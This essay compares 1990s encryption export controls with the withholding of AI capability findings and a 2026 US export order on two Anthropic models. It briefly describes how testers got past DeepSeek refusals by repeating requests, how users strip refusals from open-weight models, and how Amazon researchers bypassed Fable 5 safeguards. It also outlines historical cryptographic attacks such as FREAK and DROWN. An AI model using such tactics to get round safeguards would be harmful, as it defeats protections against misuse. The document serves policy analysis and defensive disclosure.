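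Most of the encryption export rules of the 1990s came too late to keep the technology exclusive. PGP came out in June 1991, and people abroad had it almost at once. The Commerce Department's rules came 66 months later, in December 1996. Foreign equivalents already existed when most of the decade's rules came out, so officials could still hope only to slow adoption.

Keeping an AI finding unpublished does more good than harm at first, but developers have only months to use that advantage, while the NSA had hoped for years. AISI describes the lag before others catch up as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models may prepare. Its value depends on how much software makers and network owners can fix before it closes.

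### What would last

The six things that a developer, tester or government might withhold stay exclusive for very different lengths of time. Nobody has measured these periods directly, so the estimates below come from the lags and cases in this section. The biology estimate is the least certain.

| Withheld | What others already have | How long the rest may stay exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a capability exists | The main kinds, such as finding software flaws | Weeks, once people outside the developer know |
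| The score | Scores for models on sale | Until release, then days or weeks |
| The elicitation method | Command-line tools, repeated attempts, simple prompts | A few months |
| The test materials | Public benchmarks | Possibly years |
| Harmful outputs: attack code | Attacks on old flaws | Until a repair appears, or several months |
| Harmful outputs: biological procedures | Much of the general science | Unknown |
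| The model | Open-weight models some months behind | The weights indefinitely, the abilities for 2 to 7 months or more |

**The fact that a capability exists.** In November 2026 Anthropic privately shared mathematical results from unreleased Claude models with outside cryptographers and the US government, including a faster way for a quantum computer to solve problems that underlie two new encryption standards. The method works only in theory and at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), researchers in the field learned of the finding after a workshop at MIT in the middle of the month.

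Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that two weeks of rumours followed, and that some people claimed on social media that RSA, a much more widely used system, had been broken. Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. The secret that leaked was that something important existed, and the public heard a distorted version of it.

Commentators disagreed about who was to blame. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* (2026) that there was "little reason to keep it secret for so long", since the result did not threaten online security. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, thought everyone else should have waited for the disclosure. The delay was useful. Anthropic's statement,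 reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), says the company tested whether the method could become a practical threat, and the outside cryptographers had their own assessment ready on the day of publication. Checking a result takes weeks, so keeping it secret for only weeks can be enough.

A developer that leaves a score out of its system card hides little once the model is on sale, because customers can test the model themselves, as Vals and A Security did. A score for an unreleased model stays exclusive longer, but it matters less over time because the next model usually does better.

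AISI's testers used no special elicitation methods and still measured lags of only a few months. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, they repeated the request a few times until it complied. Users of open-weight models can also remove refusals themselves, so they don't need many of the secret methods for getting past them. A method that depends on months of extra training with private data could stay exclusive longer, but a stronger model may later do the same tasks without it.

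A good private test can stay useful for several generations of models if its owner runs it carefully. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers, so it did not have to send its private questions to the Chinese developer. Questions for a closed model usually pass through someone else's computers. A test can also become too easy to be useful while it is still secret. On one set of school mathematics problems in CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so the set could no longer distinguish between them. A private set of the same difficulty would have had the same problem.

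Attack code can lose its exclusivity when software makers repair the flaw, because the repair shows where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after Firefox's makers had published the fixes but before they had sent them to users. The attacks worked on six releases, needed only one click from the victim, and cost roughly $1,000 per release. Withholding Anthropic's attack on such a flaw would protect users until the fix was public, but then an attacker with an open-weight model could write his own, and users' remaining protection would be a fast update.

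The evidence on biological procedures is much thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. AISI's warning against extending its hacking results applies most strongly here. Since the work also takes laboratory skill, a procedure may stay out of reach for years after a model first writes it down. Not knowing how long that will last is a reason to be slow to release it.

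A developer can keep its model's weights private unless someone steals them, but other developers can build models with the same abilities. At AISI's estimated prices, a full run at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an expensive model is banned, an attacker can save money by switching to a cheaper one that can do the same task.

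### When a restriction has outlived its use

A developer or government that withholds something can check from time to time whether secrecy still buys any delay. Four observations would suggest that it does not:

- A model that anyone can download gets the same result on the same test, with ordinary tools.
- Someone outside has published the finding or the method, or the people whom the restriction was meant to stop are already using it.
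- Most users have installed the repair for the flaw that the withheld attack exploits.
- Models can recite the answers to a private test, or all the strong ones get nearly full marks.

The first check is the easiest to organise. A testing institute that holds a withheld finding can repeat the test on each leading open-weight model as it comes out. In July 2026, this would have shown that Kimi K3 could sometimes complete the network attack, so there was little benefit left in hiding that AI models could do so. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the browser in any of 41 tries, so details of how closed models did that were still worth protecting.

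How reliable a model must be depends on the attacker. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts could be enough for many criminals, because if runs with Kimi K3 cost about as much as with GLM-5.2, ten attempts would cost about $460, which they could afford. An attacker who gets only one chance before the defenders notice needs a far more reliable model, so the restriction might stay useful for longer against such an attacker.

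A general index is a poor substitute for this check. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model on Raschka's index after 64 days, but that average could hide a large weakness in one dangerous skill, as Kimi K3's results did. It is also easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't, since another tester with better prompts may succeed where the first failed. Most lags measured in 2026 were between two and seven months, so an annual review would often come too late, and a review every three months would fit the evidence better.

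## Who bears the cost of a restriction

A restriction that lasts only a few months may still be worthwhile if it mainly hinders attackers. The encryption controls did not single out attackers, because hostile governments already had strong ciphers, while bank customers, shoppers and companies used whatever came with their American software. Those users' losses depended on how easily a thief or a competitor could break the encryption the rules allowed.

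### Breaking the 40-bit key

In July 1995 Hal Finney posted a recording of an encrypted Netscape session on the internet and challenged readers to find its 40-bit key. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, announced a month later that he had found it. According to his message in the archives of Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, he used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions. The search took eight days and covered just over half the possible keys. His break is probably the one that Blaze and colleagues credited to two French students. Another group had found the same key about two hours before him.

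Netscape replied that breaking one session would cost at least $10,000 in computing time. In January 1996 Integrated Computing Engines, a computer maker, put the cost at $584, according to a press report circulated on the Cypherpunks mailing list. The company was advertising its own $83,000 machine, so it had a reason to choose a low figure. Either sum was too much to spend to steal one credit card number, but not to read a rival's bid for a contract. Wells Fargo had just started letting customers manage their accounts through Netscape.

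The price of breaking a 40-bit key kept falling. In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a test message encrypted with such a key. Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (1997) that he had done it in just under three and a half hours on the university's workstations. They tested about 28 million keys a second, according to a list of such searches that Clayton kept at Cambridge. That is roughly the speed Blaze and colleagues had calculated for a single $400 chip.

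| Date | Searcher | Key length | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | Doligez | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| August 1995 | Internet volunteers | 40 bits | Computers across the internet | Under 32 hours |
| January 1997 | Goldberg | 40 bits | University workstations | Under 3.5 hours |
| 1997 | Internet volunteers | 56 bits | About 14,000 personal computers | 4 to 5 months |
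| Early 1998 | Internet volunteers | 56 bits | Tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | EFF | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours |

### The machine that broke DES

Officials cited the 1997 search for a 56-bit DES key as evidence that they could not practically break DES. Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that the FBI did not have 14,000 computers to run for four months on one message. At a House hearing in June 1997, Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, asked the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to find a key. Crowell answered that a 64-bit key would take 7,000 years.

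EFF built a machine to rebut such claims. A personal computer controlled about 1,500 custom chips that each tried many keys at once. The computer checked only the few candidates that the chips could not rule out. The machine started on RSA's latest test message on the morning of 13 July 1998 and found the key on the afternoon of 15 July, after searching a quarter of the keys. At its final speed, it would have needed nine days to try every key, or four and a half days on average to find the right one.

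EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives a budget of about $210,000, with $80,000 for design and testing and $130,000 for parts. Fewer than ten people worked on the machine, none full time, and volunteers wrote the software in four or five weeks. The final cost was under $250,000, or roughly $1,000 a message over three years of continuous use. The machine could have tried every 40-bit DES key in about 12 seconds.

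Crowell's answer may have been right about the Cray, but a Cray is a general-purpose computer and poorly suited to searching for keys. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values as a 56-bit one, so EFF's machine, at less than a tenth of the Cray's price, would have needed a little over three years on average to find one. EFF was campaigning against the controls and wanted DES to look weak, but RSA set the test, and EFF published the complete design so that others could check it.

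Michael Wiener, a cryptographer, had already published a design for a million-dollar DES-breaking machine in 1993, and 1996 estimates by Blaze and colleagues also suggested that DES was vulnerable. EFF said that such papers had not changed the public debate and that people kept using DES. A December 1997 survey found DES in 281 foreign and 466 American products. Two months after EFF, a small non-profit, showed that it could break DES, the White House announced that companies could export products with 56-bit keys, the length DES uses, without a key-recovery plan.

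### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

The government stopped requiring weak keys in January 2000, but programmers had already built support for them into SSL (now TLS), the protocol that secures web connections. Browsers and websites agree on an encryption method when they connect, and many website owners left the export-grade methods switched on. These seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer requested them.

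On 3 March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which works as follows:

1. The browser asks the website for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The website replies with a 512-bit public key, the longest that the export rules had allowed.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
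5. The attacker, who has worked out the matching private key, can read and alter everything that follows.

The last step, breaking the key, took hours on rented computers and cost about $100, according to the security news site Threatpost. That was too slow to do while a user waited for a page to load, but many websites kept the same weak key for days, so an attacker could break it in advance.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for websites that still accepted these keys. On the day of the announcement, 36.7 percent of servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted them. Their list of exposed sites included the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and MIT. The NSA's website was vulnerable too. The attack also required a browser with the bug, and Internet Explorer, Safari, and Chrome on Android phones all had it.

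Logjam, which another team published later in 2015, did the same to Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a different way for two computers to agree on a secret key. The attack needed no bug in the browser, because the website signs the numbers it sends but not the method it has chosen, so an attacker can pass off export-grade numbers as ordinary ones. Most vulnerable sites shared the same few numbers. After a week of computation on each of the two most common ones, the team could break any connection that used them in about a minute.

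*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) went further, because the victim's browser did not have to accept weak encryption. The team recorded modern, strongly encrypted connections, then looked for a server that used the same private key and still supported SSLv2, a 1995 protocol version. They sent it altered copies of the recorded key material and asked for a 40-bit export cipher. The server's reply depended on only 40 secret bits, few enough to try every value, so each useful reply revealed a little of the original message. After about 40,000 connections to the server, the team could decrypt one out of every 1,000 recorded sessions.

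| Attack | Export-grade remnant | Computing needed | Trusted web servers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 2015 | 512-bit RSA keys | Hours, about $100 per key | 36.7% |
| Logjam, 2015 | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman numbers | A week per number, then a minute per connection | 3.4% (8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular) |
| DROWN, 2016 | 40-bit ciphers | Under 8 hours, $440 | 22% (33% of all secure web servers) |

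The DROWN attack exposed 33 percent of secure web servers, though only 17 percent supported SSLv2 themselves. The other 16 percent were exposed because they shared a private key with another machine that did. A careful website owner could lose protection because of an old server elsewhere in the company.

These percentages count exposed servers, not thefts. The export rules were only one of the causes. FREAK depended on a programming error, and website owners had had 15 years to switch the old methods off. A faster version of DROWN, which took under a minute on one processor, exploited a mistake in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rather than breaking a 40-bit key. But without the rules there would have been no export-grade methods to fall back on. Adrian (2016), who had worked on the DROWN paper and helped to track FREAK, concluded in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*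 that the regulations had damaged the protocol's design enough to harm people using modern encryption. His point is hard to dispute, since the people exposed in 2015 included Americans, for whom the rules had never required a weak key.

### Self-censorship and other causes

The controls may also have discouraged research, a harm that would not show up in any product. EFF claimed in its account of the DES machine that researchers feared prosecution for publishing and could not be persuaded to enter the field. But the same account describes an "explosion of academic and private sector interest" in cryptography over the previous 15 years, and it names no researcher who stayed away. The National Research Council had also found no lasting discouragement from the NSA's voluntary review of papers.

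EFF's conduct is better evidence. It sold the book describing its machine only on paper, because posting it on the internet might have been a crime, and Zimmermann supplied software for printing the code so that readers could scan it. EFF planned to let American cryptographers use the machine remotely but thought the rules might prevent it from admitting foreigners. The research still came out, but in a less convenient form and with fewer collaborators. Vendors gave up more, and one company removed all the cryptography from its product. Nobody counted the papers and products that people abandoned before anyone else had heard of them.

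Bernstein, who spent years in court fighting the controls, has since warned against blaming them for too much. In his 2024 cr.yp.to post *The sins of the 90s*, he calls government rules one of many sources of weak cryptography, and weak cryptography one of many reasons for security failures on the internet. He was answering Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who had argued that freeing encryption helped corporate surveillance grow. According to Bernstein, 95 percent of SSL connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA, yet customers still shopped at Amazon, whose revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999.

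He also recalled that other flaws were very easy to find at the time, and that attackers could exploit many of them more easily than they could break a 512-bit key. In September 1995, for example, Goldberg and David Wagner showed that Netscape's browser chose its keys so predictably that they could find one within a few hours on a single workstation, and a longer key would not have helped. Patents were another obstacle, since the one on RSA did not expire until 2000.

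Bernstein's concession carries weight because it weakens his own side's case. Stronger encryption gives little protection when attackers have easier ways in, so the controls did less harm in the 1990s than their critics often claimed. The concession matters less for the attacks of 2015 and 2016, because by then browser makers had closed many of the easier routes and the old export-grade methods were still there.

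### What defenders lose when a finding stays private

Export controls led vendors to include weak encryption settings that attackers could still exploit 15 years later. Withholding an AI capability finding adds no such weakness, but it can leave an existing flaw in place. For example, a flaw that a model discovers in a hospital's record system was there before the test, and the harm comes from leaving it unfixed. The OpenSSL mistake behind the faster version of DROWN was present in releases from 1998 to early 2015, although anyone could read the source code. A tester who had found it in 2005 and told nobody would have left users exposed for another ten years.

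People need different things from a finding depending on what they can do about it. The table is inferred from the kinds of findings described so far.

| Who | What they need to know | Can the developer tell them privately? |
|---|---|---|
| Software maintainers | The exact flaw and how to reproduce it | Yes, if it can find them and they have time |
| Hospitals and other users of the software | How quickly attackers can now exploit a flaw, and which updates are urgent | Rarely, because there are too many of them |
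| Regulators | The score, the test conditions and how hard the testers tried | Yes |
| Outside safety researchers | The method, and enough results to repeat or dispute the test | Only those it selects |

A hospital usually cannot repair the software it buys, but it can install updates sooner or disconnect an old machine. Epoch AI's report that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 gives a hospital a reason not to leave an update for next month, and the hospital does not need the attack code to act on it. If the finding had been limited to the developer and a few officials, the hospital would have kept to its old schedule while attackers with the same open-weight model sped up.

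How much secrecy helps with a particular software flaw depends on timing. Suppose attackers will find the flaw on their own after four months, and the software's maker needs six months to write a fix and get it to users.

| Who learns of the flaw at the start | Attackers can use it from | Repair reaches users in | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 |
| Only the AI developer and officials | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 |
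| The software's maker as well | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 |

Complete secrecy delays the danger but does not shorten it, because the maker starts on a repair only when the attacks begin. Telling the maker privately limits users' exposure to the repair time minus the time attackers need to begin their attacks, and eliminates it if the repair comes first. The example assumes that nothing leaks and that the maker works equally fast in each case. In practice a maker may work faster when the public knows about the flaw, which is an argument for setting a publication date.

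Anthropic's handling of the flaws that Mythos Preview found resembles the last row. It set a 135-day deadline for publishing the details. That is about four and a half months, close to the lower end of AISI's range for how far open-weight models trail on hacking. If Anthropic waited much longer, the flaws would often stop being secret before it published them. But makers had repaired very few of the flaws when Anthropic reported on them. There were too few people to fix them, so publishing all the details at once would have helped attackers more than defenders. Private notice also reaches only the people the developer thinks to tell, and Anthropic had given only a limited group access to the model itself.

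### Telling defenders without arming attackers

The researchers who found export-grade attacks in 2015 and 2016 dealt with the same problem by telling the main software makers first and then the public. Aviram and colleagues gave advance notice of DROWN to the OpenSSL project, Google, IBM, Cisco and Amazon, and to the government computer-emergency teams of Germany and Israel. They could reach the people who wrote the software with a few dozen e-mails, but needed a public announcement to reach the owners of 11.5 million vulnerable web servers.

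Publishing the FREAK flaw got many servers repaired quickly. Durumeric and colleagues offered a test that anyone could run and listed popular sites that were still exposed. The share of trusted servers accepting the weak keys soon fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent. Outsiders also found that far more browsers had the bug than its discoverers had first thought, including Internet Explorer. But people using those browsers were exposed until a patch arrived. Among the million most popular sites, which had more to lose, the share accepting the weak keys fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent, so a public warning does not ensure a repair.

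It is easier for AI developers than it was for the FREAK team to publish a warning without enabling an attack, because a description of FREAK also explained most of how to carry it out. For the model that solved 22 of 40 hacking tasks, a developer could publish the types of task, the score, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and how well human experts did on the same tasks. It could withhold the practice networks, the answer key and any working attack code. Regulators and hospitals would lose almost nothing, but outside researchers could not repeat the test exactly.

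The reporting standard STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum's tiers apply this idea to biology tests. Neither settles how much to reveal about elicitation, though readers need those details to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. The case for withholding is stronger for biological procedures because few defenders could use them, but a health agency still needs to know that the test took place and how far the model got.

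If AI developers withhold capability findings, outsiders may have to repeat the work at their own expense. John Gilmore, who led the project to crack DES, said that when the government "won't reveal relevant facts", private researchers have to establish them. His team spent most of $210,000 and 18 months showing what published estimates had already implied. The team could do this because DES was public and anyone could buy chips, but outsiders have no copy of an unreleased model.

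The officials who defended DES did at least describe the equipment they had in mind. Freeh named the Cray and Litt named the 14,000 personal computers, so specialists could see that both men were talking about the wrong tools for breaking DES. If the officials had told Congress only that the risk was low, nobody outside the government could have spotted the mistake. When an AI developer reports a low level of danger without saying which tools the model had or how many attempts it was given, readers can't spot a similar mistake.

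## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department still has the licensing powers it used on encryption, and it has tried them on AI models twice. In January 2025 it issued a rule on exporting model weights, but four months later it said it would not enforce the rule. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two models that customers could reach only over the internet. Neither measure stopped anyone from publishing test results. But a finding about one model's safeguards reportedly prompted the June order, and the government never fully explained its reasons, so the order is the closest modern trial of the approach used on encryption.

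### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule mainly changed the controls on advanced AI chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, it also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The rule did not cover published weights, so its drafters started from the position on published material that the encryption rules had reached in 2000. It did not apply to ordinary users of closed models either.

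On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Thompson Hine. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, dates its formal removal to 19 November 2026. The department therefore still had a control on model weights in its regulations when it turned to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it relied on other provisions.

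### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that he also told several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking such models. Results from a classified process may never reach the public, so this instruction comes closer to keeping evaluations secret than the export order did.

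The export order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before it sent either model to any other country or released it to any foreign person, wherever that person was, including Anthropic's foreign employees. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter.

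Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a rule or inviting comments. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Egan 2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*; Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), but never to cut off access to an AI model.

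Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *From PGP to Mythos* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), a TechCrunch article, cites accounts that this took about 90 minutes. Anthropic said the loss of Fable affected hundreds of millions of people. Americans who downloaded Netscape's browser in the 1990s had lost access to the strong version in a similar way. In both cases the rule allowed Americans to use the strong product, but the seller could not separate them from everyone else.

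### The reasons given

The reported trigger was a finding by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and partner, that they could get round some of Fable's safeguards. Franceschi-Bicchierai reports that American officials were also alarmed because Anthropic had given Mythos access to a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China, which the company denies. The two reports together explain the order better than either does alone, because a weakness in Fable's safeguards is a poor reason to withdraw Mythos from vetted partners, who already had a version with fewer safeguards, and suspicion of one partner is a poor reason to withdraw Fable from the public.

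The two sides gave different accounts of what happened before the letter. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that the company had refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening as the order, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the bypasses disclosed to it had exposed minor flaws or produced harmless answers.

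Politics makes the government's motive for the order harder to judge. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supplier, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. The government reportedly had no plans then to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, though concern about those abilities alone would have been a reason to look at those models too.

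Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. The department has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders have had to choose between Sacks's summary and Anthropic's. In 1996 Clinton said he was withholding the evidence on foreign encryption because it was classified, but in June 2026 the department gave no public reason for withholding its evidence.

### Partial release and withdrawal

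On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that this let Anthropic supply more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after it began.

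| Dates in 2026 | Customers with Mythos 5 | Customers with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | A small number of security partners | The general public |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | Approved US organisations | None |
| From 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding more | The general public |

The more dangerous model became available again first because officials could approve its users by name. In 1998, officials similarly opened exports of strong encryption to banks, insurers and hospitals before opening them to ordinary customers.

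Before Fable came back, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). By the company's figures, the classifier blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, and those requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Sellers of encryption software in the 1990s could not have made a repair like this, because a downloaded copy of PGP stayed as it was.

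The same post lists four commitments to the government:

- Designated officials will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- Anthropic will tell officials promptly about serious ways round its safeguards, and will show them its threat-intelligence reports before it publishes them.
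- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The timing suggests a bargain, but Anthropic did not call the commitments a condition of the withdrawal, and it said they partly reflected work already under way. The commitment most relevant to capability findings is the promise to show reports to officials before publication. It resembles the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, when authors could ignore the agency's objections. Anthropic did not say whether officials may ask it to change a report. If they do, it may find refusing harder than a professor did, because the Commerce Department could take its models off the market again. Lau and colleagues report that the department said it "reserves the right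 to reevaluate" its decision.

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute requires a developer to get approval for a model before selling it, and Rozenshtein argued that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic agreed with much of this, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. So Anthropic objected to how the government had used the power, whereas many opponents of the encryption controls thought the government should not have the power at all.

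### Anthropic's foreign-availability argument

Anthropic's main defence, made on 12 June, was the old argument that other public models could do the same thing, in this case find without any bypass the software flaws that Fable was reported to have found. On 30 June it said that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all identified them. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and Anthropic said that all eight models it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

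Seven of those eight models are American, so only Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot in China, counts under the old foreign-availability test. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did not deprive foreigners of anything in the Amazon report.

But the order covered the models, and they could do far more than the report described. Anthropic said in the same post that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. By that account, no foreign product of comparable quality existed. The dispute is about how much of Mythos's ability a person could have got out of Fable. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government said that the bypass gave Fable Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic said the bypass exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos.

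The Amazon report and a record of the government's own tests would probably settle this. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That agreement would count for a great deal if CAISI had published the results itself, but they were reported by Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them.

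Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One of its four measures is how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models, which is a version of the availability test. The others are how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much skill it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. On the last measure, a technique that is already online rates as more dangerous. Critics in the encryption dispute treated wide circulation as a reason for the government to give up its controls, but with a hosted model it is a reason to act quickly, because the developer can still block a technique that everyone knows.

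### The request about GPT-5.6

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, a developer that is evidently OpenAI announced that it had previewed its new models' abilities to the government and would start with partners whose participation it had shared with officials. It called the arrangement a "short-term step" toward a wider release within weeks. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) quotes the announcement without naming the company.

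OpenAI complied but objected, saying it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default." It had less to lose than Anthropic, because it had not yet released the model and no customer depended on it. A licence requirement cites a law, so a company can ask a judge whether that law allows it, but a request gives the company nothing to appeal. The request also restricted Americans directly, which an export order cannot do. When OpenAI agreed, Anthropic's public model had been off for two weeks, so OpenAI had an example of what the government might do instead of asking.

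### Whether using a model is an export

In the 1990s, the written law clearly gave the government authority over encryption exports, and the plaintiffs argued mainly that the rules were unconstitutional. The June 2026 order raised the more basic question of whether a person who prompts a model and reads the answer has received an export.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for finding such a risk. They found no precedent for using the second provision to restrict every foreigner in the world,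 whether a Canadian programmer or a Russian intelligence officer.

Rozenshtein distinguished three things the department might have been controlling. They fit the law to different degrees and would have stopped different people.

| Controlled item | Fit with export law | People stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good, because the weights are the technology itself | Mainly Anthropic's foreign employees |
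| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer is information needed to make or use a controlled item | Foreign users who obtain such answers |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful | All foreign users |

Lutnick's letter was broad enough to cover all three. The broadest reading is hard to reconcile with the department's own earlier guidance. Its advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that remote use of software was not an export unless the user also received technology or source code, and companies have relied on them since. In 2016 the department added that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology inside it, according to the Harvard Law Review.

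The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access could extract some of the technology over time through distillation, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. According to the essay in Harvard Law Review, there is no good reason for the possibility of laborious extraction to change the rule for AI when it did not do so for software.

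If dangerous model answers count as controlled technology, a tester who shows a foreign colleague an unpublished transcript containing working attack code has exported that code. But the Commerce Department's rules exempt most published information, so the tester might remove much of the transcript from control by posting it publicly. To prevent that, the department would have to forbid publication, which would be a prior restraint.

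One customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June, according to *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Its developers in Canada had lost the tool they were working with, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to set the order aside. Its founder told Bloomberg that the government could do the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The department withdrew the order a week after the company sued, and no ruling on its legality is known as of early December 2026.

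The case may end as Bernstein's did, with the government relaxing its position before a court makes a final ruling. Legion can still argue that the dispute is not over because the department has kept the right to change its position.

### Switching off a hosted model

The order had a weaker legal basis than the 1990s encryption controls but was much easier to enforce. It stopped everyone within hours. Franceschi-Bicchierai's comparison with PGP and the controls on spyware, which ran under a headline about export controls that never stopped anyone, therefore fails on that point. Anthropic held the weights, its models also ran through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all four companies are American. Nobody could rebuild Fable from anything Anthropic had published, the way Norwegian volunteers had rebuilt PGP from a book.

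The department needed all of those conditions. It could not have done the same to a Chinese developer, or to an American one that had already released its weights for download.

The order is also poor evidence of how long such a restriction can last. It ended three weeks after the models came out, too soon for anyone to catch up, since the shortest lag measured for an open-weight model in 2026 was 64 days. Few customers had time to move elsewhere. The encryption controls lasted for decades, long enough for firms like Brokat to build a business on supplying what American companies could not.

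During the 18 days, the order restricted access to the models but not information about them. Anthropic publicly described the disputed finding on the first evening, and nothing in Lutnick's letter prevented it. People could still read about Mythos's capabilities, although nobody outside Anthropic could use the model.

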